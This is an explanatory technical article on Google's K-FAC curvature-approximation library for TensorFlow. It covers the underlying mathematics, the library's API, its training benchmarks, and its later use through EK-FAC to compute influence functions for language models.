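# Google's K-FAC Library for TensorFlow and Its Legacy for Influence Functions

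## How K-FAC approximates a network's curvature

In 2017, Google released a K-FAC library for TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. The library speeds up the training of neural networks by using a compact estimate of how a network's loss curves as its weights change. This estimate later became important for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, because both tasks require multiplying a gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, which takes a lot of computation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a refined form of K-FAC to do this for language models with up to 52 billion weights.

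K-FAC stands for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced the method in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, purely as a way to train networks. Understanding it requires knowing what a curvature matrix is and why one would invert it.

### Gradients and curvature matrices

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss L, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the labels in its training data, such as the class of an image or the next word of a text. The gradient ∇L lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, so it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Ordinary gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction.

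The gradient carries no information about how quickly the slope itself changes. For that one needs the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which has one row and one column for every weight. Together they give a quadratic approximation to the loss for a small change δ in the weights w:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇Lᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

If this quadratic is bowl-shaped, its lowest point lies at δ = −H⁻¹∇L, and Newton's method jumps straight there. For example, the two-weight loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has gradient (100x, y). Gradient descent needs a step size below 0.02 to converge, because above that x overshoots by more each time. At a step size of 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Newton's method divides each component of the gradient by its curvature and reaches the minimum in one step.

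The loss surfaces of real networks curve downward in some directions, so Newton's method can head for a saddle point instead of a minimum. The usual remedy is to replace H with a matrix C that describes a surface curving upward in every direction. *Second-Order Optimization*, a University of Toronto lecture (Grosse, 2022), shows that the step −C⁻¹∇L then always starts off downhill. Two substitutes for H are important for K-FAC.

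One is the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. For a squared-error loss, the chain rule splits the Hessian into two sums over the training examples:

H = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + Σ r ∇²f

Here f is the network's output for an example and r is the residual, the gap between output and label. G keeps the sum on the left and drops the one on the right, which is equivalent to computing the Hessian H as if the outputs were linear in the weights. For other losses, G = E[JᵀH_out J], where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and E is an average over the data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the error of using G in place of H by the size of the residuals. G is close to H when the model fits its data well and equals H when the fit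 is perfect.

The Fisher matrix F starts from probabilities. A network that classifies images or predicts words assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible label y for an input x, and

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where x comes from the training data and y is a random draw from the network's own predictions. No second derivatives appear in this formula, so it is not obvious that F has anything to do with curvature. But Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that F is also the average Hessian of the loss when the labels come from the model. The true Hessian is the same average with the labels from the training set.

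For the most common losses, F and G are the same matrix. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. Suppose the network turns its raw output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability given to the correct label. Then H_out = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. This expression doesn't contain the label, so it makes no difference whether the label came from the data or from the model. With squared error, H_out is the identity matrix, so the same argument applies. Language models with softmax outputs are an example of the softmax case, so work on them can treat F and G as interchangeable.

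### Why the labels come from the model

Using the training labels in the formula for F, instead of sampling labels from the model's distribution, gives a different matrix, which machine-learning researchers call the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues argue that this name is misleading, because estimating F by sampling requires labels drawn from the model's distribution, and the training labels come from somewhere else.

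A model with a single weight shows how the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels, can misstate the curvature. The model predicts wx, with squared error and noise of variance one. The true curvature for one example is x², whatever the label, and the gradient is rx up to sign, where r is the residual. When labels are drawn from the model, r² averages one, so the Fisher matrix equals the true curvature. With the training label, the result is r²x², which is a hundred times too large if the residual is 10 and zero if the residual is zero. Dividing the gradient by r²x² gives a step proportional to 1/(rx), which is tiny when the model is far off and enormous when it is nearly right, the reverse of what an optimizer needs.

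Kunstner and colleagues found the same problem in an ordinary linear regression, where the empirical Fisher distorted the direction of the updates and made them worse than those of plain gradient descent. They chose simple problems as counterexamples, and they acknowledge that methods built on the empirical Fisher often work well in practice, perhaps because they adapt to gradient noise rather than curvature. The distinction matters to anyone using a K-FAC implementation because some third-party versions use the empirical Fisher. Some statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for the correct matrix whenever the inputs come from a finite data set, so it is safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on the term.

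### The natural gradient and damping

The natural gradient, F⁻¹∇L, is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Its original motivation was geometric. Gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the weights move, although some weights affect the predictions much more than others. The natural gradient measures it by how much the predictions change, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For a small step δ, this divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, so the method can take large steps in directions that barely change the predictions.

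Martens considers this account incomplete because it doesn't clearly explain why such a step should lower the loss more than an ordinary one. He interprets the natural gradient as Newton's method with F in place of H. In his view, it makes faster progress because its quadratic approximation of the loss is more accurate and less conservative than the one implicit in gradient descent. This view seems more useful, since it also implies that the method will fail wherever the quadratic approximation is inaccurate. It doesn't explain why F and G work so much better than the Hessian itself, which Martens considers an open question.

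Damping is the standard protection against that breakdown. It adds a positive number λ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix F before inverting it, giving (F + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue ν is the curvature along that direction. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ scales its component in each direction by 1/ν, and damping changes this factor to 1/(ν + λ). With λ = 0.01, the factor for a direction of curvature 10 barely changes, from 0.1 to 0.0999, while the factor for a direction of curvature 0.000001 falls from a million to about 100. Damped updates therefore behave like Newton's method where the surface is steeply curved and like gradient descent where it is nearly flat. Damping also guarantees that the inverse exists even when F has eigenvalues of exactly zero, as it often does.

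K-FAC relies on damping more heavily than exact methods do. In *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, Grosse and Martens (2016) list three approximations that λ has to compensate for: the loss is only approximately quadratic, F only approximates the Hessian, and K-FAC's matrix only approximates F. A large λ compensates for all three, but it also masks the curvature in low-curvature directions, where second-order methods have the most to gain.

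### The approximation for one layer

A fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output, takes a vector a with M entries, computes s = Wa, where W is a P × M matrix of weights, and applies a nonlinear function to s. Appending a constant 1 to a handles bias terms. To build the Fisher matrix, one runs an example through the network, samples a label from the network's predictions, and applies backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output back to the input. For this layer, backpropagation yields a vector g, the derivative of the sampled label's log-probability with respect to s.

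The weight in row i and column j affects the result only through sᵢ, where it multiplies aⱼ, so its derivative is gᵢaⱼ. The derivatives for all the layer's weights therefore form the outer product gaᵀ. Grosse and colleagues call this a pseudo-gradient because it is computed using a sampled label rather than the true one.

The next step uses the Kronecker product, written ⊗. For two matrices B and C, B ⊗ C is the matrix formed by replacing each entry of B with that entry times C. If B is M × M and C is P × P, the product is MP × MP. The Kronecker product is convenient because its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two smaller inverses: (B ⊗ C)⁻¹ = B⁻¹ ⊗ C⁻¹.

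Stacking the columns of gaᵀ into one long vector gives a ⊗ g. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average outer product of that vector with itself:

E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

Everything up to here is exact. K-FAC now replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S

A records how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the pseudo-gradients at its output. Suppose V is a gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as W. Multiplying it by the inverse of A ⊗ S comes down to

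S⁻¹VA⁻¹

and nobody ever has to write out the big matrix.

K-FAC makes two independence assumptions. It treats different layers as independent, which sets every block of F that links one layer to another to zero. Within each layer, it treats the inputs a as independent of the pseudo-gradients g. This second assumption would hold exactly in a linear network with squared error, because g would be random noise passed back through fixed matrices. It no longer holds exactly with nonlinear functions, because the way g is passed back depends on which units the input has activated. Martens and Grosse say that the approximation is a major one and unlikely to become exact under any realistic conditions.

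Martens and Grosse's evidence for K-FAC's approximation is empirical and rather small in scale. They compared the exact and approximate Fisher matrices for the middle layers of a network with 20 units per layer, partly trained to recognize handwritten digits, and found that K-FAC reproduced the coarse structure. They also derived a formula for the error, which is zero if the inputs and pseudo-gradients are jointly Gaussian, but they knew of no argument that these quantities should be Gaussian in practice. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show how good the approximation is for layers with thousands of units.

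Estimating A and S takes little computation. The ordinary forward pass already produces a, and an extra backward pass with sampled labels produces g. Martens and Grosse found that one such pass was enough for a good estimate. A and S also stay the same size however much data is used to estimate them. This is an advantage over the older approach of solving for the step iteratively, which never stores F but has to go back to the data at each iteration.

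### What the factors save

A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and no bias has a million weights. Its block of the curvature matrix has a row and a column for each weight, so it has 10¹² entries, while A and S have 10⁶ each. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix by standard methods grows with the cube of its number of rows, so inverting A and S instead of the full block reduces computation by an even larger factor than it reduces storage.

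| | Exact block | K-FAC factors A and S |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 | two of 1,000 × 1,000 |
| Entries | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Storage at 4 bytes per entry | 4 terabytes | 8 megabytes |
| Operations to invert, roughly | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the Kronecker step. For three such layers, Grosse counts 9 trillion entries in the full matrix, 3 trillion when the layers are treated as independent, and 6 million with the Kronecker factors.

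In general, the inversions take on the order of M³ + P³ operations per layer, compared with (MP)³ for the exact block. Even this is a burden during training, because the weights keep changing and the inverses become outdated; Martens and Grosse recomputed theirs only every 20 steps. In influence calculations the weights stay fixed, so, as Grosse and colleagues note, the inverses can be computed once and reused for every influence query.

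Damping breaks the shortcut for the inverse, because A ⊗ S + λI is no longer a single Kronecker product. Martens and Grosse instead damped each factor separately, adding π√λ to the diagonal of A and √λ/π to the diagonal of S, where the constant π balances the scales of the two matrices. The product of the damped factors equals A ⊗ S + λI plus two unwanted cross terms. This approximation often worked better than exact damping, for reasons they described as "still somewhat mysterious". The later eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC can add λ directly.

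### Links between layers and shared weights

The 2015 paper also includes a version of K-FAC that relaxes the assumption that layers are independent. An entry in the inverse of a covariance matrix reflects how much one variable helps to predict another once all the rest are known. The derivative of a given weight is likely to be best predicted by other derivatives in the same layer, followed by those in the layers directly above and below, since backpropagation passes information only between neighbouring layers. The inverse of F should therefore be close to block-tridiagonal, with its large entries in the blocks for single layers and for adjacent pairs. In the small test network, Martens and Grosse saw this pattern in the inverse but not in F itself. This also helps to justify the simpler version of K-FAC. Dropping all links between layers approximated F rather poorly but its inverse reasonably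 well, and the update uses only the inverse. The block-tridiagonal version was more accurate but required more complicated matrix algebra and more computation.

Layers that reuse their weights require further assumptions. A convolutional layer applies one set of weights at every position in an image, and a recurrent layer applies one matrix at every time step. The gradient for such a layer is a sum over positions, Σ gₜaₜᵀ. Its second moment contains a term for every pair of positions, so independence between a and g is no longer enough to reduce it to a single Kronecker product. For convolutions, Grosse and Martens also assume that the statistics are the same everywhere in the image and that pseudo-gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. They consider the first assumption fairly innocuous because anyone who chooses a convolution has already made it implicitly. The second seems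 stronger, but it described the networks they examined quite well. Recurrent layers need comparable assumptions about time steps. The same problem arises in language models, which apply each layer's weights at every token.

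## The TensorFlow library and its use for training

Martens and Grosse wrote their original K-FAC code in MATLAB and ran it on a single GPU. *Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximations* (Ba, Grosse and Martens, 2017) introduced a TensorFlow version that divided the work among several processors. Google released its own library later that year.

### Releases and developers

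The library first appeared as `tf.contrib.kfac`, a module in TensorFlow 1.4, which Google released on November 7, 2017 (*Announcing TensorFlow r1.4*). A month later, the Google researchers Johnson and Duckworth presented the module in a talk, *K-FAC and Natural Gradients* (2017). Their slides carry the names of Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind. The speakers thanked James Martens, James Keeling and Noah Siegel of DeepMind, Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, Olga Wichrowska and Alok Aggarwal of Google Brain, and the TensorFlow team.

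The code soon moved out of TensorFlow. Ecosyste.ms' *An implementation of KFAC for TensorFlow* lists the separate repository, `tensorflow/kfac`, as created on February 1, 2018, and last changed on February 11, 2022. The release list in piwheels' *kfac* runs from version 0.1.0 in April 2018 to version 0.2.4 on February 12, 2022. PyPI's *kfac 0.2.4*, the package's page on the main index of Python software, still showed that version as the latest in November 2026.

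### A training step in the code

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and uses it to update the parameters. An ordinary optimizer needs only that gradient, but K-FAC also needs each layer's inputs a and pseudo-gradients g, so the library needs a record of where the layers are.

In the 2017 version, users supplied this information by hand through a `LayerCollection` object. After the line that computed a layer's output, they added a call to `register_fully_connected` with the layer's weights, input and output. For a convolution, they called `register_conv2d` and also passed the stride and padding, which determine where on the image the layer applies its weights. A final call registered the network's output scores as a probability distribution over classes, from which the library sampled its labels.

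Johnson and Duckworth promised automatic registration soon, but Ba and colleagues already had a form of it. Their program searched TensorFlow's graph of operations backwards from the gradient of each group of weights. If a matrix product or a convolution had produced the gradient, the program used a Kronecker-factored block. For small groups such as biases, it computed an exact block. Google's library later gained a helper, `get_layer_collection()`, that registers a whole model written in Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. The helper raises an error if the model has a trainable layer outside six supported types, or a loss other than squared error or a variant of cross-entropy.

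Once training starts, the library keeps a moving average of the factors A and S for every layer. With the default decay of 0.95, each update is

A ← 0.95 A + 0.05 A_batch

and likewise for S, where A_batch is the estimate from the current batch. The influence of any one batch therefore halves about every 14 updates. A plain average over all batches would be less noisy, but the weights change during training, so old estimates describe a network that no longer exists. Martens and Grosse used the same value of 0.95, except that they began with a plain average for the first 20 iterations.

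The library splits the curvature work into two operations. `cov_update_op` updates the averages, and `inv_update_op` inverts the factors. Users can run the first often and the second rarely to save time. For example, actorcritic, a third-party package built on the library, inverts the factors at fixed step intervals. It starts doing so only after an initial run of "cold updates" with a different optimizer.

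The optimizer then computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹ for each layer, where V is the layer's ordinary gradient and both factors include damping. It multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds momentum, a fraction of the previous update, to smooth successive steps. It can also scale down any update v so that vᵀFv does not exceed a chosen value c, which limits the change in the network's predictions rather than in its weights. If c is 0.01 and a proposed update has vᵀFv = 0.04, the optimizer halves the update. Ba and colleagues used this limit throughout their ImageNet training, lowering c over time instead of using a learning-rate schedule.

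### Estimation modes

The library offers six ways to estimate the curvature matrix, which differ in the vectors it backpropagates through the network. The developers describe all six in `FisherEstimator.__init__()`.

| Mode | Matrix | Method |
|---|---|---|
| `gradients` (default) | Fisher | Sample labels from the model's predictions |
| `empirical` | Empirical Fisher | Use the training labels |
| `curvature_prop` | Fisher | Send back random combinations of the outputs |
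| `exact` | Fisher | Loop over every output |
| `curvature_prop_GGN` | Gauss-Newton | As `curvature_prop` |
| `exact_GGN` | Gauss-Newton | As `exact` |

Curvature propagation, the method behind the two `curvature_prop` modes, uses the fact that F can be written as BBᵀ for some matrix B. If u is a vector whose entries are 1 or −1 at random, the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average of (Bu)(Bu)ᵀ is BBᵀ, or F. One backward pass therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of F without sampling a label. The exact modes remove this noise, but their computation grows with the number of outputs, to roughly 1,000 times as much for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The library still applies the Kronecker approximation to their results, so the final estimate of F is not exact.

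The default is the method of the original K-FAC paper. The `empirical` mode is subject to the distortions that Kunstner and colleagues found.

### Automatic damping, step size and momentum

K-FAC's steps are large, and a fixed damping value λ that works early in training can be far too big or too small later. The library can adjust λ with the Levenberg-Marquardt rule, an old technique from numerical optimization that Martens and Grosse adapted. It compares the change in the loss after an update with the change that the quadratic approximation predicted:

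ρ = actual change / predicted change

If ρ is above 3/4, the approximation is trustworthy and the rule multiplies λ by a constant ω, less than 1. If ρ is below 1/4, the rule divides λ by ω. By default, the library checks ρ every five steps and sets ω to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. For example, if the quadratic predicts that the loss will fall by 0.10 and it falls by 0.09, λ drops by 23%. If the loss falls by only 0.02, λ rises by 29%. Measuring the actual change takes one more forward pass, which adds little computation when it happens only every five steps.

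The step size and the amount of momentum can also come from the quadratic. Let Δ be the update that K-FAC proposes and δ₀ the previous update. The optimizer looks for the combination αΔ + μδ₀ that minimizes

∇Lᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(F + λI)δ

where δ stands for the combined update. With only two unknowns, the minimum is the solution of a 2 × 2 system of equations:

(α, μ)ᵀ = −Q⁻¹c

Each entry of Q has the form vᵢᵀ(F + λI)vⱼ and each entry of c has the form ∇Lᵀvᵢ, where v₁ is Δ and v₂ is δ₀. F is the exact Fisher matrix for the current batch, without Kronecker approximation. The function that assembles the system, *def _compute_qmodel()*, never builds F. It multiplies Δ and δ₀ by Bᵀ and takes inner products of the results, since vᵢᵀFvⱼ = (Bᵀvᵢ)ᵀ(Bᵀvⱼ).

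K-FAC's approximation thus determines the direction of each step, and the exact matrix determines its length. Martens and Grosse found this rescaling essential. In one of their test networks, the raw proposal Δ failed to reduce the loss unless the damping was very strong. With rescaling, they could use much weaker damping and got a larger improvement from each step.

They described the complete method as virtually free of the need for tuning. Later experience suggests that this was too optimistic. Ba and colleagues carefully tuned learning rates and damping by hand, and the TensorFlow library leaves the automatic features off unless the user asks for them. *Curvature Estimation*, from the library's successor KFAC-JAX, states that automatic step sizes and momentum don't currently work very well unless the batch is very large or grows during training. This makes sense because the method estimates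 both the slope and the curvature from a single batch.

### Why K-FAC is not a drop-in replacement

TensorFlow's optimizers share a common interface, so users can normally switch between them by changing one line. K-FAC loosely follows this interface, but in the optimizer class's constructor, `__init__()`, the developers warn against treating it as a "drop in replacement" for simpler optimizers. One difference is registration. Another is that the basic optimizer class leaves users to run the covariance and inverse operations themselves, although a subclass, `PeriodicInvCovUpdateKfacOpt`, runs them on a schedule.

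The damping λ has the same units as the loss, so anyone who multiplies the loss by ten has to multiply λ by ten as well. When several processors train copies of a network together, TensorFlow users conventionally divide the loss by the total number of examples in the batch, but K-FAC requires dividing it by the number of examples on each processor. With eight processors, a user who follows the usual convention supplies a loss eight times too small, and nothing in the training code would look wrong.

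### Curvature without the optimizer

`FisherEstimator` can also be used without the optimizer, which Johnson and Duckworth listed as a bonus feature. Given a collection of registered layers and a damping value, it can multiply any vector by the inverse of the approximate Fisher matrix. It can also multiply vectors by other powers of the matrix or by its Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix that serves as a kind of square root. A researcher could use these operations, for example, to draw random weights from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the inverse curvature.

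Influence functions use the same multiplication but with fixed weights, so the moving average is no longer justified and an equal average over many batches is better. The rest of the method still applies.

### How much faster did networks train?

Researchers measure K-FAC's speed in both number of steps and wall-clock time. A K-FAC step requires more computation than an SGD step, up to several times as much according to Martens and Grosse. If each step took three times as long, K-FAC would be slower overall even if it needed only half as many steps.

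In 2015, Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The three were trained on images of handwritten digits, synthetic curves and faces. These problems were a standard benchmark because they were hard to optimize. The baseline was well-tuned SGD with momentum, and both methods ran on the same GPU. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per step. Part of that came from batch size, since K-FAC's batches grew from 1,000 examples to the entire training set over 500 steps while the baseline's stayed at 250 or 500. But K-FAC was also much faster in wall-clock time, which is the fairer comparison.

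Without its special form of momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the baseline, so the curvature matrix alone doesn't explain the gain. Martens and Grosse reported error only on the training images, because they were studying optimization rather than how well the networks handle new data. The more elaborate block-tridiagonal version made 25% to 40% more progress per step than the simple one, but most of that advantage disappeared when they measured progress per unit of time.

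K-FAC's progress per step also grew much more with batch size than SGD's. Large batches are easy to divide among processors, which motivated the distributed version. Ba and colleagues computed gradients on several GPUs, collected the curvature statistics on another, and inverted the factors on CPUs while training continued. The optimizer used the latest inverses available, even if they were somewhat out of date. A step took only 5% to 10% longer than an SGD step on the same batch. They simulated the distributed system on a single server with eight GPUs.

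The paper's main tests used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, K-FAC trained 3.5 times as fast as SGD with standard batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. But much of that lead came from a weak baseline. Computing the normalization over larger groups of images made SGD about twice as fast and reduced K-FAC's advantage to between 1.5 and 2 times, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of a factor of two.

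The gain was 1.5 times on AlexNet, an older classifier with a layer of 9,216 inputs. For a layer that wide, A is too large to invert regularly, so Ba and colleagues split it into a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for positions in the image and one for channels. On ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, they reported a significant speed-up only for the early part of training. They also used less varied training images than usual and did not aim for the best accuracy. Batch normalization helped K-FAC's networks perform better on new images but did not make them train faster.

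Johnson and Duckworth tested ResNet-50 on SVHN, a set of 600,000 small photographs of house-number digits. K-FAC needed 2.3 to 7.8 times fewer steps than SGD. As the batch size grew, SGD had to process more examples to reach the same loss, while K-FAC needed about the same number. Their slides don't include training times. If each K-FAC step took 10% longer than an SGD step, as in the distributed system, K-FAC would train 2.1 to 7.1 times faster. If each step took three times as long, K-FAC would be slower than SGD at the low end of the range and 2.6 times faster at the high end.

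These tests are good evidence that K-FAC sped up the training of medium-sized image networks in 2017, particularly with large batches. But K-FAC's developers ran all the tests, and the networks were tiny by current standards (ResNet-50 has 25.5 million weights).

### K-FAC as an optimizer in 2025 and 2026

K-FAC is still a research tool rather than a usual way to train large models, partly because it needs more memory than standard optimizers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, A, S and their inverses hold four million numbers, while Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, stores two million. K-FAC also inverts matrices, which becomes unstable with the 16-bit numbers that large networks train with to save time and memory. Interest in the method continues, and Dangel and colleagues wrote a 2025 tutorial for newcomers, with code that readers can run.

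Active development has moved to KFAC-JAX, a Google DeepMind library for JAX, a newer framework for numerical computing. piwheels lists *kfac-jax* releases from version 0.0.1 in April 2022, two months after the last release of K-FAC for TensorFlow, to version 0.0.8 on February 25, 2026. Its audience seems to be small. Anaconda recorded 530 downloads of version 0.0.7 by March 2026, about ten months after that version's release, though Anaconda is only one of the library's distributors. FermiNet, a neural network for calculating the quantum states of electrons in molecules, extends the library.

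KFAC-JAX finds layers automatically, though the user still has to register the loss. It traces the user's loss function to get a list of its operations, then looks for patterns that match known layer types. JAX doesn't directly provide derivatives with respect to intermediate values in a function, so the library rewrites the function to take an extra input for each layer, set to zero, and add it to the layer's output. The derivative with respect to this input equals the derivative with respect to the output, which is the vector g that K-FAC needs.

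The library has three curvature estimators:

- `BlockDiagonalCurvature` treats layers as independent, and the optimizer uses it to precondition gradients. By default it applies Kronecker factors to fully connected and convolutional layers and a diagonal matrix to layers that only scale and shift their inputs.
- `ExplicitExactCurvature` stores the whole matrix, which is feasible only for toy networks.
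- `ImplicitExactCurvature` multiplies vectors by the exact matrix without storing it, but cannot multiply by the inverse. It supplies the quadratic for automatic step sizes.

KFAC-JAX supports only those three layer types, and according to its documentation, it doesn't support layers that reuse their weights, including recurrent and attention layers. Attention is central to modern language models, so the library can't handle them without extensions.

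Other software provides K-FAC without an optimizer. The PyTorch library curvlinops, for example, offers it only as a matrix to multiply by. Users can choose sampled labels, training labels or an exact calculation over all outputs, much like the modes of the TensorFlow library.

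## From curvature to influence: how EK-FAC is used

An influence function uses the inverse curvature matrix of a trained model to estimate how the model's output would change if one training example had more weight. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017.

### The influence function

Suppose the weights w minimize J, the average loss over N training examples. Now add the loss L of one more example, multiplied by a small number ε. The minimum moves to a point w(ε) where the total gradient is zero:

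∇J(w(ε)) + ε∇L(w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dw/dε) + ∇L = 0, where H is the Hessian of J. Therefore

dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇L

By the chain rule, an output f of the model changes at the rate

−∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L

This is the example's influence on f. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding a copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N corresponds to removing the example. For language models, Grosse and colleagues let f be the log-probability of a completion given its prompt, so a positive influence means that giving the example more weight would make the completion more likely.

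A simple average shows how the estimate works. If 100 numbers have a mean of 5 and the loss for each number x is ½(w − x)², the best w is the mean, and H is 1. For a new number, 15, the gradient is −10, so the influence function predicts that adding it will raise the mean by 10/100, or 0.1. The actual increase is 0.099.

### Why retraining is a poor match

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. They have many equally good minima, so H can have eigenvalues of zero and no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training early, at a point where H can have negative eigenvalues. Several studies found that influence scores often disagreed with the results of removing an example and retraining.

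*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the disagreement between influence functions and retraining to five sources. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while an influence function describes changes near the current weights. Damping keeps the estimate even closer to those weights. If training stopped early, a retrained network may differ mostly because it trained for longer, not because an example was removed. The other two sources are approximation errors. The influence function extrapolates along a straight line, and software only approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

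They measured all five in models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In the neural networks, the differences in what the two procedures measure were the largest, and the two ordinary errors were at least ten times smaller in most of these networks. In regularized logistic regression, which has a single minimum, all five were small.

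### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the effect of fitting one extra example while keeping the network's weights and outputs close to their present values. If w₀ denotes the present weights, whether or not training has converged, the PBRF gives for each ε the weights w that minimize

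(1/N) Σ D(yᵢ(w), yᵢ(w₀)) + εL(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

where yᵢ(w) is the network's output for training example i. D is the Bregman divergence, the difference between the loss ℓ at the new output and a straight-line extrapolation from the old one:

D(y, y₀) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y₀) − ∇ℓ(y₀)ᵀ(y − y₀)

For a squared-error loss of ½(y − t)², where t is the label, D is half the squared change in the output. For softmax outputs with cross-entropy, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. In both cases D does not depend on the label, so simply continuing to train the network does not lower it.

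When ε is zero, w₀ is the exact minimum, because D and the distance penalty are both zero there and never negative. The earlier derivation then applies with a different matrix of second derivatives. D has zero slope at the old outputs, which removes the term that separates H from the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, and the distance penalty contributes λI. The score becomes

−∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L

*Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasizes that this is the exact influence for the PBRF. It is exact only as a rate of change, so extrapolating it to a whole example still introduces some error. Unlike in training, damping is part of the definition here, so changing λ changes the quantity that the score estimates.

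On networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with the actual change in test loss after removing an example. They removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and calculated these Pearson correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | PBRF |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.99 |
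| VGG13 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme points, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01. Rank correlations with the PBRF were also less uniform, at only 0.52 for LeNet. Still, the contrast is large. The PBRF has become a common way to justify influence scores for neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation.

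Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't depend on exact retraining. That seems right, but the PBRF gives weaker support for claims about what a model would have learned without a certain text. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes that require several layers to develop together, such as the formation of complex circuits.

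### Solving anew for every query

The difficult part of the score to compute is the inverse-Hessian-vector product. A study usually has a few queries and many training examples, so researchers compute (G + λI)⁻¹∇f once per query and then take its inner product with each training gradient.

Koh and Liang did this with an iterative method called LiSSA. Starting from r₀ = ∇f, it repeats

rⱼ = ∇f + rⱼ₋₁ − α(G̃ + λI)rⱼ₋₁

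where G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data and α is a step size. After enough steps, αrⱼ approaches the desired product. LiSSA never has to store G, but each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often need thousands of steps.

As in gradient descent, the steepest direction limits the step size α, which slows convergence along flatter directions. Each step multiplies the error along a direction of damped curvature c by 1 − αc. If c ranges from 0.01 to 10, α can be at most about 0.1, and coming within 1% of the answer along the flattest direction takes about 4,600 steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ). In this example, stopping after 500 steps would add 0.02, twice the curvature of the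 flattest direction.

LiSSA also has to start again for every new query, whereas K-FAC can reuse the same inverted factors.

### How EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues

K-FAC's weakness is its assumption that a layer's inputs and pseudo-gradients are independent. George and colleagues proposed a partial correction in 2018, originally to speed up training. Their method, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC or EK-FAC, starts by splitting each factor into eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

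A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ

The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the columns of Q = Q_A ⊗ Q_S. In K-FAC, each eigenvalue is the product of one eigenvalue of A and one of S, so a layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP eigenvalues that depend on only M + P numbers. EK-FAC keeps Q but estimates all MP eigenvalues separately. If d is the layer's pseudo-gradient as one long vector, the new eigenvalue for direction i is

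Λᵢ = E[(Qᵀd)ᵢ²]

This is the mean squared component of the pseudo-gradient along that direction, which is the Fisher matrix's actual curvature there. Damping then simply adds λ to every eigenvalue. To multiply a gradient V by the damped inverse, one computes

Q_S[(Q_SᵀVQ_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ)]Q_Aᵀ

where ⊘ divides entry by entry and Λ is arranged in the same shape as V.

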